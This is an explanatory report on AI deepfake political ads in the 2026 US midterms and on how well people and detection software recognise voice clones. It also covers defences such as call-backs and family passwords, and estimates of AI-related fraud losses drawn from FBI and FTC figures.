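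Advertisers reply that AI saves time and money. Political strategists say AI video is persuasive, cheap and quick to make, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Greenwood (2026) notes in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that speed is useful to campaigns because they face tight election deadlines. But some of the money saved would have gone to performers, so this reply doesn't answer their objection.

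### What the midterm totals count

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026). Deck credits the figures to Poynter, a journalism institute.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI advertisements by May and 164 by early September, when spending on them was just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By 11 October it had found 220, with more than $137 million in spending, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

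The 3,000-fold increase is so large partly because the group found less than $50,000 in spending on AI advertisements in 2024. If it missed $1 million that year, the increase to $187 million would be about 180-fold. The $187 million is still less than 2% of the $10 billion or more that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

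The totals measure the cost of showing the advertisements, not making them. The 220 advertisements in the October count averaged more than $620,000 each. An advertisement's whole budget counts even if its only AI-generated content is a handshake used in place of stock footage.

Most of the advertisements came from Republicans. Deck puts their share at 90% of advertisements, but in the October count it was 81% of advertisements and 88% of spending, so Deck's figure may be a share of spending. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI advertisements because party leaders such as Donald Trump have supported the industry.

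### Deepfakes of opponents and other AI images

Wesleyan's totals combine deepfakes of real people with other AI-generated pictures. The examples below show how much the two differ. Most come from *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), and the park conversation comes from *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

| Advertiser | What the AI images show | AI label |
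|---|---|---|
| Ken Paxton, Senate candidate in Texas | His opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible and calling God "nonbinary" | Appears after 20 seconds |
| Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group | Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments | None |
| Front Line Action, an outside campaign group | Abdul El-Sayed, Senate candidate in Michigan, playing a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken |
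| Bruce Blakeman, candidate for governor of New York | Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani talking in a park | None |
| Bruce Blakeman | A Tooth Fairy who can't afford to give children money | Not reported |

All of these except the Tooth Fairy are deepfakes of opponents. Some campaigns were both targets and users of AI. In a Kentucky primary, one advertisement showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, while advertisements supporting him showed his challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole (Axios, *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, 2026). Campaigns also make deepfakes of their own candidates, such as a video by Representative Josh Gottheimer's campaign of him boxing with Trump (Caldwell, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, 2026).

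Deepfakes probably make up a larger share of the Wesleyan count than of all AI advertisements. Michael Franz, another co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, says in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the group catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI. A fake Barack Obama patting a candidate on the back, for example, attracts more attention than a fake handshake between strangers.

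A deepfake can also contain a politician's real opinions. Rogelberg calls the speech in Paxton's advertisement fabricated, while Dale Leal says it quotes remarks that Talarico had made. Both can be right, because the advertisement put his remarks into a speech he never gave. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released another deepfake, in which Talarico appears to talk to the camera for more than a minute. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that social media posts used against Talarico were real but the clips of him reading them were fake. Quoting the posts on screen would have given viewers the same information without faking footage of him.

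Front Line Action similarly defended its El-Sayed advertisement, saying it was based on his public statements and reporting about him and his associates. Ossoff said the deepfakes of him put the country on a slippery slope towards "the destruction of truth in political debate".

### How many advertisements disclosed AI

Only 27% of the 220 advertisements had a label disclosing AI, according to Greenwood. The true share is probably lower, because the Wesleyan team found some of the advertisements by searching for AI labels. For example, if the team found all of the roughly 60 labelled advertisements but only half of the unlabelled ones, there would be 320 unlabelled advertisements instead of 160, and about 16% of the total would have labels.

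The unlabelled advertisements also had larger budgets. In the September count, they made up 69% of advertisements and 78% of spending, which works out to about $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for labelled ones.

Campaigns can often legally run AI-generated advertisements without labeling them. No federal law specifically regulates AI in political advertising. Solender counts four states that prohibit certain political deepfakes and 27 others that require some form of disclosure. The Ossoff advertisements did not need a label because Georgia has no disclosure requirement. In New York, which requires disclosure, the state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August 2026 about Blakeman's use of AI.

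### How viewers respond

Most voters say they dislike these methods. Greenwood cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. 84% objected even to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. These answers don't show how people react to an actual advertisement.

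Experiments suggest that a deepfake can damage a politician's reputation. For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues showed 278 Dutch participants either a real video of a Christian Democrat politician or a version in which he seemed to joke about the crucifixion. People who saw the deepfake thought less of him, but not of his party. The study measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted or changed how people voted.

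Labels may not stop AI-made advertisements from influencing voters. Ridout fears that voters who recognise an advertisement as AI-made may still absorb its message. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a similar idea in three experiments with 673 participants in total, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched deepfake videos of people who seemed to confess to wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the videos' influence, but some participants still relied on a confession even when they believed the warning that it was fake.

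AI labels can also hurt the advertiser. In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 Americans political advertisements with and without these labels. Viewers thought less of the candidate whose advertisement had a label, so campaigns have a reason to leave labels out unless the law requires them.

Companies have a similar reason to hide their use of AI. *AI in Disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared online advertisements that used AI-generated pictures with ones that used conventional pictures. Viewers clicked on the AI advertisements 0.76% of the time and on the others 0.65% of the time, and the AI pictures that didn't look AI-made did best. The advertisers chose which kind to use, so the difference may partly reflect their products or skill. The study covered only still pictures, and a talking avatar might put off more viewers.

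### Consent and disclosure law in December 2026

In the United States, consent to a commercial clone is mainly a matter of state law. Besides the general right to control one's likeness, California and New York have had rules on performers' contracts since January 2025. A clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital copy is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. An actor who signed away "all uses in any medium" without a lawyer or union could challenge a clone made under that clause.

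New York's disclosure rule for synthetic performers is easy to apply to a wholly invented influencer but harder to apply to a stock avatar copied from a little-known paid actor. The rule excludes identifiable people, and the actor's friends could recognise the avatar even if nobody else did.

Political deepfakes are harder to restrict because the US Constitution strongly protects political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds. Texas makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video intended to injure a candidate, but only in the 30 days before an election. Most state laws require labels instead of banning deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide by the law firm Wiley.

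Federal law also forbids broadcasters from censoring candidates' own advertisements, so a television station can't reject one just because it contains a deepfake. But stations may refuse advertisements from outside groups, including the one Ossoff wanted taken down.

The EU's duty to label deepfakes applies to both companies and campaigns. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not this duty. It also gave the makers of existing AI generators a few extra months to add marks that software can read. For an obviously satirical or creative work, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a short notice may be enough.

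An advertisement like Paxton's would be hard to show to European voters on the largest platforms, even with a label. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU in October 2025 because they considered the EU's new transparency rules for such advertising unworkable.

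## Can people or software recognise a clone, and what protects them if not?

People are poor at recognising voice clones, at least of speakers they don't know. Software does much better than people on clean recordings but makes far more errors on compressed audio, such as telephone calls. The most promising protections, such as calling back on a known number, don't depend on hearing the difference between a clone and a real voice, but researchers have tested few of them.

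### Who is speaking, and is the voice real?

Researchers ask listeners whether a clone sounds like the same person as in another recording and, separately, whether the voice is real or AI-made. A family-emergency scam depends on the listener mistaking the clone for a relative, and a mother who thinks she hears her daughter may never wonder whether software made the voice.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 people living in the United States. They first posted the study in October 2024, so the clones are at least two years old.

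In the identity task, 304 people heard pairs of short recordings with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were AI-made. The typical (median) listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.

Another 300 people heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

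The identity result depends heavily on the recordings. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the one it copied in 59% of responses, but they recognised two real recordings of one person as the same speaker in only 69%. That gap of 10 percentage points is smaller than the 17 in the earlier study, though the two studies used different cloning software and averaged their results differently.

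Tang and Groh also checked how well speaker similarity scores predict listeners' judgements. The best of 11 networks accounted for 61% of the variation in listeners' answers that was not due to chance. When a clone and a real recording both had high scores, listeners were less likely to accept the clone, so the scores make clones look somewhat more convincing than they are.

### Measuring discrimination with d′

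A listener who calls every voice AI-made will catch every clone without being able to hear any difference. To separate skill from suspicion, psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI voices that listeners call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real voices they call AI. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1.

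In the Barrington study, the hit rate was 0.608 and the false-alarm rate was 1 − 0.674 = 0.326:

d′ = z(0.608) − z(0.326) = 0.274 − (−0.451) = 0.725

A d′ of 0 means that listeners cannot tell the two apart. A listener who favours neither answer would get 69% right with a d′ of 1 and 84% with a d′ of 2. The 0.725 here corresponds to 64%.

### Other listening tests

Clones are harder to spot than voices that AI has invented. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave British listeners 40 real voices mixed with either 40 invented ones or 40 clones. The average d′, a measure of how well listeners told real voices from artificial ones (0 is no better than chance), was 1.30 for the invented voices and 0.10 for the clones. Listeners judged the real voices human 81% of the time when the other voices were invented, but only 62% when the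 others were clones. The team had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues.

The largest test of this kind is an online game described by Müller and Choong (2026) in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on real recordings and the output of 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but their accuracy on real speech was 64.1%, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all speech rather than worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech.

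The figures suggest that players' suspicion changed and that they also became worse at telling fake from real. That ability, measured as d′, was 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026 when calculated from the percentages, and a change in suspicion alone would have left it the same. The 2026 average also includes fakes from many older systems. Players spotted only 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, which a beginner would probably use.

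*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could distinguish AI voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. AI and human voices each read the four scripts once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, and d′, a measure of how well they could distinguish the two, was close to zero.

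The team counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the 37.5% doesn't mean listeners did worse than guessing. Someone who was unsure about a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average. The d′ is the more useful result, but it comes from only two AI voices and two human speakers, and the AI voices were stock voices, not clones. Many listeners treated "um" and pauses as signs of a human, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both the AI and human scripts.

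*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey experiment, shows that people can identify most AI voices because they are suspicious of voices in general, rather than because they can tell AI from human. According to a summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, participants identified 70.3% of AI voices but recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the scenario.

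The table compares these results. Lavan's and Bhatti's teams reported their own d′ values, and the others are calculated from the percentages.

| Study | Listeners | AI voices | AI voices identified | Real voices identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
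| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems of many kinds | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Stock voices | Not given | Not given | About 0 |
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100, including some who read transcripts | Six voice models | 70.3% | 24.3–45.8% | −0.16 to 0.43 |

All these listeners heard prepared clips, knew they were in a study and had no money at stake. Those judging whether a voice was real were listening for fakes, which few people do when they answer the phone. A frightened parent on a bad line would probably do worse than these listeners.

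Knowing the speaker could make a clone easier or harder to detect. Someone who has heard a voice for 30 years may notice a wrong rhythm that a stranger would miss. But Tang and Groh cite research showing that people are better at recognising a familiar voice across different recordings, so a relative might also attribute a clone's small faults to crying or a cold.

### Does a familiar voice make people pay?

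Heiding and colleagues measured willingness to comply as well as recognition. Their 4,100 participants were chosen to represent American adults online. Each heard or read one scam and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five scams, 16.5% of those who got the AI versions said they would or might. The highest figure, 36.1%, was for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress.

This does not show that cloning a relative's voice more than doubles compliance, because the voice did not belong to any participant's sister and its script differed from the others. A human voice asking for a donation achieved 32.6% compliance without pretending to be a relative. How persuasive participants found the caller predicted compliance better than how human the voice seemed, which suggests that the story matters more than the sound quality.

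The closest thing to a field test is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in a staged scam. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice from what looked like a trusted number. The researchers found the combination "highly persuasive". But the study had only seven pairs and no comparison call in an unfamiliar voice, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the clone rather than the number.

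*Users really do answer telephone scams* (2019), by Tu, Doupé and colleagues, reports ten experiments in which 3,000 people at a university received fake scam calls without warning. A false caller ID significantly increased the chance that they would reveal their Social Security number. None of the calls used a cloned voice. A similar experiment could compare a relative's cloned voice with a stranger's voice, using the same false number for both, but it would be hard to justify deceiving thousands of people about a relative in danger.

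### How detection software works

Detection software looks for traces that speech generators leave in the sound. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes several. Developers train generators to keep their average error low, which can smooth away details specific to one person's mouth and throat. A generator may also pronounce common words in the right accent but rare words in the wrong one.

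Older detectors measure features of a recording that engineers chose by hand, such as the energy in each frequency band. Newer ones often start with a large speech model that has learned patterns from unlabelled recordings, according to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (2026). In both designs, a classifier trained on examples of real and fake speech then gives the recording a score, and the software flags it if the score passes a threshold.

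A stricter threshold catches more clones but also flags more real people. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings flagged equals the share of clones missed. At an equal error rate of 8%, a detector flags 8 of every 100 real recordings and misses 8 of every 100 clones.

### Results on clean recordings

The best commercial detectors are almost perfect on clean clips. Podonos runs a public comparison of detectors and keeps the correct answers secret. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 results for 28 detectors on 4,524 short clips, half of them real. Thirteen detectors got more than 95% right. Two from Neural Defend, where Selvarajan and colleagues work, shared first place with three errors each.

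Other products did badly at the settings their makers chose. Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender's flagged 53.7% of the real recordings it accepted. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, little better than guessing. Selvarajan and colleagues blame old training data, since developers trained many of these detectors on fakes made with technology from 2018 or earlier.

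The top scores probably overstate how well the leading detectors work. Most vendors ran their own software and sent in the answers, and each can see its score before deciding whether to publish it. The real speech comes from three public collections, which developers may have used to train their detectors. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* also acknowledges that the test covers only English and will need new fakes as generators improve.

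### Results on compressed and unfamiliar recordings

Compression removes some of the detail that detectors rely on. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives error rates for one detector on three collections, before and after ordinary compression with MP3 and similar formats. A lower rate in kilobits per second means heavier compression.

| Recordings | Original | 48 kilobits | 24 kilobits | 12 kilobits |
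|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, made in a laboratory | 0.34% | 0.83% | 5.65% | 7.97% |
| In-the-Wild, collected online | 8.28% | 8.02% | 10.94% | 25.13% |
| FakeOrReal, mixed sources | 11.35% | 14.48% | 24.47% | 35.78% |

On the laboratory speech, the heaviest compression multiplied the error by 23. One common mobile phone format uses 12.2 kilobits per second. It is designed for speech, so it may do less damage than an MP3 at the same bitrate, but an ordinary call also removes frequencies above about 3,400 hertz.

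A detector can also fail on uncompressed speech that differs from its training data. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that the detector MoLEx had an error of 0.03% on In-the-Wild and 31.94% on recordings from a 2022 detection contest. *Speech DF Arena* (2026) compared detectors on 14 collections and found none consistently the best.

Larger models have narrowed the gap on some tests. The best model in *DetectZoo* (2026) had an equal error rate of only 1.20% on In-the-Wild, but that collection dates from 2022, before the current generation of cloning software. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that leading detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy fell by about half when they were tested on deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024. Guessing scores 0.5 on that measure and a perfect detector scores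 1, so a detector that was nearly perfect before would have done little better than guessing.

Cloned voices remain difficult to detect on phone calls. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) found that a broad set of sound measurements became unreliable on narrowband phone audio. Four measurements of one resonance of the throat and mouth held steady, but they were too weak for a competitive detector on their own. In *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), real and fake speech overlapped heavily after severe simulated call damage until the team's own system processed them. In Luong, Liu and colleagues' *RADAR Challenge 2026*, 33 teams tried to detect fakes despite compression, noise and echo, and the organisers concluded that the problem was far from solved.

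*On Deepfake Voice Detection* reports that training detectors on fakes that had passed through real telephone systems improved accuracy by 39% in a laboratory test and 57% on real-world recordings, more than switching to a larger model did. Podonos has also prepared telephone versions of its clips but had not published results for them by the end of October 2026.

### Why screening every call is harder

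When clones are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make a large share of a detector's alarms false. Suppose a phone company screens a million calls, of which 1,000 contain a clone. A detector with Neural Defend's error rates on clean clips would catch all 1,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000 real callers, so half its alarms would be correct. Pindrop's detector came 13th in the same test, missing 3.7% of fakes and flagging 6.2% of real speech. At those rates it would catch 963 clones and flag about 62,000 real callers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct and people would soon learn to ignore them.

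A bank can use a less accurate detector more easily than someone screening private calls, because it can respond to an alarm with an extra security question instead of ending the call. Screening private calls also means letting software listen to them, which many people would refuse.

### Training and warnings

Training people to recognise fake speech has had little effect. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their judgments. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after 15. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up.

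Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions, because listeners in their study judged longer clips more accurately. They did not test this in a live call, and a longer conversation also gives a fraudster more time to apply pressure.

Warnings have mixed results. For *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024) made fake scam calls to 72 people, half of them legally blind. Some calls began with a spoken warning. Only two people pressed the key that the scam asked for, and both had heard a warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Despite the paper's title, the experiment cannot show that warnings helped, because nobody who got a call without a warning pressed the key.

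The ViKing experiment gives better evidence, because the strongest warning cut the automated caller's success rate by more than half. But the volunteers were warned before the call and were protecting invented secrets, so the effect on a real family may be smaller.

### Checks that don't depend on the voice

Kaspersky, a security company, advises people to hang up and verify the request by a trusted route. The simplest way is to ring the relative who seemed to be calling, using a number already saved in the phone. A fraudster can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but a call to the saved number normally reaches the relative's own phone. Deborah Del Mastro discovered the scam when her daughter failed to appear at the agreed pick-up spot and she rang her, according to Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026).

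Calling the relative to check can be hard, because fake kidnappers forbid their victims to hang up and a relative at work may not answer. Somebody else can ring from another phone, or contact the relative's employer or flatmate. The experiments above did not measure how many people would remember to do this under pressure.

A family password is a word relatives agree on in advance and ask for in an emergency. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* proposed this themselves, but the researchers did not test it. A recorded clip can't respond when asked for the password, and a live caller with a cloned voice would not know it. The word should not be a pet's name or anything else that appears on social media. A real accident victim might forget it, so a wrong answer does not prove fraud, but it is a reason to ring back.

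Payment delays can help against frauds that depend on speed. If a bank held a first transfer to a new recipient for a few hours, a parent who got a call from a clone of their child's voice would have time to reach the child. The delay would not protect someone who hands over cash, and it would do little for an investor who has trusted a fake adviser for weeks. It would also hold up legitimate payments, so a bank might apply it only to large or unusual ones.

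Companies can require a second person to approve large payments. This kind of check stopped the $2.85 million transfer at the New York investment firm. It helps only if the second person checks independently. If a fake executive can fool any one employee 20% of the time, two employees who check separately are both fooled only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but the figure stays at 20% if the second simply trusts the first. Approval from colleagues on the same video call is no protection either, because they may also be fake, as they all were on the Arup call.

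### Voice as a bank password

Some banks use a customer's voice as a password. The software scores how similar a caller's voice is to a stored sample and accepts callers who score high enough. Some developers train their cloning models to score well on the same measure.

Tang and Groh expect that a system trained only to match speakers will accept clones as the customer, including some that a human would hear as somebody else. Their results support this. Four of the networks they tested had error rates below 2% when "same speaker" was counted as the correct answer for a clone. If that rate applies to all 900 same-speaker pairs, each network rejected fewer than 18 of them, so it accepted more than 95% of the 400 clones even if every rejected pair contained one. These were public research models. A bank's own system may do better, because the bank can set a stricter threshold or add a clone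 detector.

A voice also makes a poor password because its owner uses it in public and cannot change it after a leak. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations should no longer accept a familiar voice without further checks. A bank should not move money on the basis of a matching voice alone. It could also ask the customer to approve the request in its app, or ring back on the number it holds. It could still use the voice to help spot fraud, since a caller who sounds nothing like the customer should be checked more closely.

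## How much fraud involves cloned voices and faces?

Americans reported losing roughly $5 million to $45 million in 2025 to calls that may have used a cloned voice, and up to $632 million to frauds that may have used a deepfake advertisement. The ranges are wide because the best official count, by the FBI, covers every complaint that mentions artificial intelligence and does not separate voice clones from chatbots. Surveys and forecasts give much larger numbers, but the best-known ones are inconsistent with reported losses.

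### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the public, counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025. That year, 22,364 of its 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) were AI-related, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. They accounted for $893,346,472 of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

The average loss was about $39,900 for an AI-related complaint and $20,700 for all complaints. This gap does not show that AI makes a fraud more lucrative, because investment fraud, which tends to take large sums, made up 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100.

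| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
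| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Other types | 5,090 | $75.2 million | Not calculated |
| Missing from the FBI's breakdown | 8,868 | $94.8 million | Not calculated |
| **Total** | **22,364** | **$893.3 million** | **4.3%** |

The FBI uses "business email compromise" to mean frauds that trick a company into sending money, including those carried out by phone or video call. Confidence fraud includes family-emergency scams, which the FBI calls "distress" scams. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams in 2025. The FBI gives that figure in its section on AI but does not make clear whether the figure covers only cases that mentioned AI.

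The breakdown omits 40% of the AI-related complaints, and the FBI doesn't explain why. The FBI also gives two figures for AI-related losses that involved cryptocurrency. They are $741.6 million in one table, or 83% of all AI-related losses, and $658.7 million in the table that accompanies the incomplete breakdown. The omitted complaints may account for the difference.

People aged 60 or over accounted for 39% of AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses. They made 14% of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20% of all complaints, perhaps because they are less likely to suspect AI or to mention it.

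### What counts as AI-related

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Nobody has to establish that the fraudster used AI, let alone a voice clone or a deepfake.

Many of the 22,364 complaints therefore probably involve no cloned voice or face. The FBI's examples include chatbots that write official-sounding emails, dating profiles and scripts. This definition would also cover a complaint about a fake investment in an "AI trading program", even if the fraudsters wrote every message themselves and showed nobody's face.

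The count also misses people who heard a clone without suspecting it, so the most convincing fakes may be the least likely to appear in the figures.

Victims of investment fraud reported more than $8 billion in losses, but they reported only $632 million of that as AI-related. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would be the same if the other losses came from frauds that used no AI.

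Some news reports treat the FBI's numbers as more certain than they are. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". As a measure of fraud with clones, the $893 million could be too low or too high, because it includes complaints that involved no clone and leaves out clones that victims didn't notice, and nobody knows which group is larger.

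Some evidence suggests that the FBI's count is too low for businesses. The group in the New York indictment allegedly took $129 million in 20 months, or about $77 million a year, more than twice the $30.3 million in AI-related losses to business email compromise that the FBI recorded for 2025. Some of the group's victims were foreign companies, and an American company might have reported a forged email without mentioning the voice on the phone.

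### Fraud that nobody reports

Most fraud victims never complain to an official body. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, cite research that found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud, or roughly one in 21, complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American business-standards organisation. The figure comes from surveys dated 2005 to 2017.

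Americans aged 60 or over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. According to the Senate Aging Committee, the FTC estimates that they may have lost as much as $81.5 billion, 34 times the reported amount.

Multiplying reported losses by 21 or 34 could greatly overstate the real total, because people who lose a lot are presumably more likely to report it. A deepfake of David Amron, a Californian surgeon, sold a $50 cream for a painful condition he treats, and some of his own patients bought it, according to AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026). A patient who loses $50 has little reason to contact the FBI. Steve Beauchamp, aged 82, lost more than $690,000, over 13,800 times as much, after he saw a deepfake of Elon Musk promoting an investment, according to the Senate committee.

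Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not show whether deepfake investment fraud was becoming more harmful in the United States. They used software to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which Americans lost money. It found 13 cases in 2024 and 21 in 2025, and estimated that between 23 and 970,166 people were harmed in 2025. The upper estimate is very close to the 970,000 EU users whom the fake Martin Wolf advertisements reached, so the software may have counted European viewers as American victims.

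The team also suggests that about 1.24 million Americans might have fallen for deepfake-enabled cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. It multiplied the roughly 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud by 20. This treats every complaint as a deepfake case, although the team acknowledges that it can't tell how many were. Only 4,356 complaints about investment fraud of any kind mentioned AI.

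### The FTC and other countries

Officials from the FTC, which runs a separate database, told Congress that consumers made 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and lost $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, contribute reports to the database, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The same loss may appear in both the FTC's total and the FBI's, so the two can't be added together.

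The FTC sorts its fraud figures by type of fraud, method of payment and how the fraudster made contact. None of these categories shows whether AI was used, but the totals do limit how much of the losses could involve it. *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) puts losses to impostors of all kinds at $3.5 billion in 2025, including $1 billion to people posing as businesses and $920 million to people posing as government officials. That leaves about $1.6 billion for all other impostors, including those who pose as relatives, whether or not they use a cloned voice.

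Reported losses to impersonation have also grown more slowly than losses to other fraud since voice cloning became widely available. They rose from $2.6 billion in 2022 to $3.5 billion in 2025, while losses to all fraud rose from nearly $8.8 billion to $15.9 billion, so impersonation's share fell from about 30% to 22%. Impostors could still have switched from older methods to clones without increasing total impersonation losses, and investment frauds that start with a celebrity deepfake may not be counted as impersonation.

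Official figures from other countries are no more specific about AI. McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) quotes the Australian consumer regulator's figure for "Hi Mum" text scams in 2022, an average loss of $5,742 per victim. It also quotes reported British losses of £1.5 million over four months to a WhatsApp version of the scam. Neither figure separates cases that involved AI, and a text scam doesn't require a cloned voice.

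Taiwan's digital ministry comes closer to measuring deepfake advertising, because it tracks advertisements that impersonate people. It reported the 94% fall in such advertisements after the country tightened its rules, but its count includes those that use stolen photographs as well as those that use deepfakes. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority says deepfakes are a growing part of the 2,589 reports it received in 2025, but doesn't say how many there were. Of these bodies, only the FBI counts cases involving AI separately.

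### Reports to helplines

Microsoft researchers analysed 531,000 fraud reports made to the Better Business Bureau and to a helpline run by AARP, an American organisation for older people. Scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025, according to AARP.

Part of that rise probably reflects growing awareness. Suppose 1,000 people hear a cloned voice each year, and news coverage raises the share who suspect AI and report it from 5% to 50%. Reports that mention AI would rise from 50 to 500 even though fraudsters made no more calls. The increase is also hard to interpret because AARP doesn't give the number of reports that mentioned AI in 2023.

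Half of the helpline's reports for 2025 concerned impostors. About 20,400 of these involved people posing as businesses or government bodies, and 700 involved people posing as relatives. Fake relatives therefore made up about 3% of the impostor reports and less than 2% of all reports. Even if every one of them had used a clone, they would be a small part of the fraud that older Americans report.

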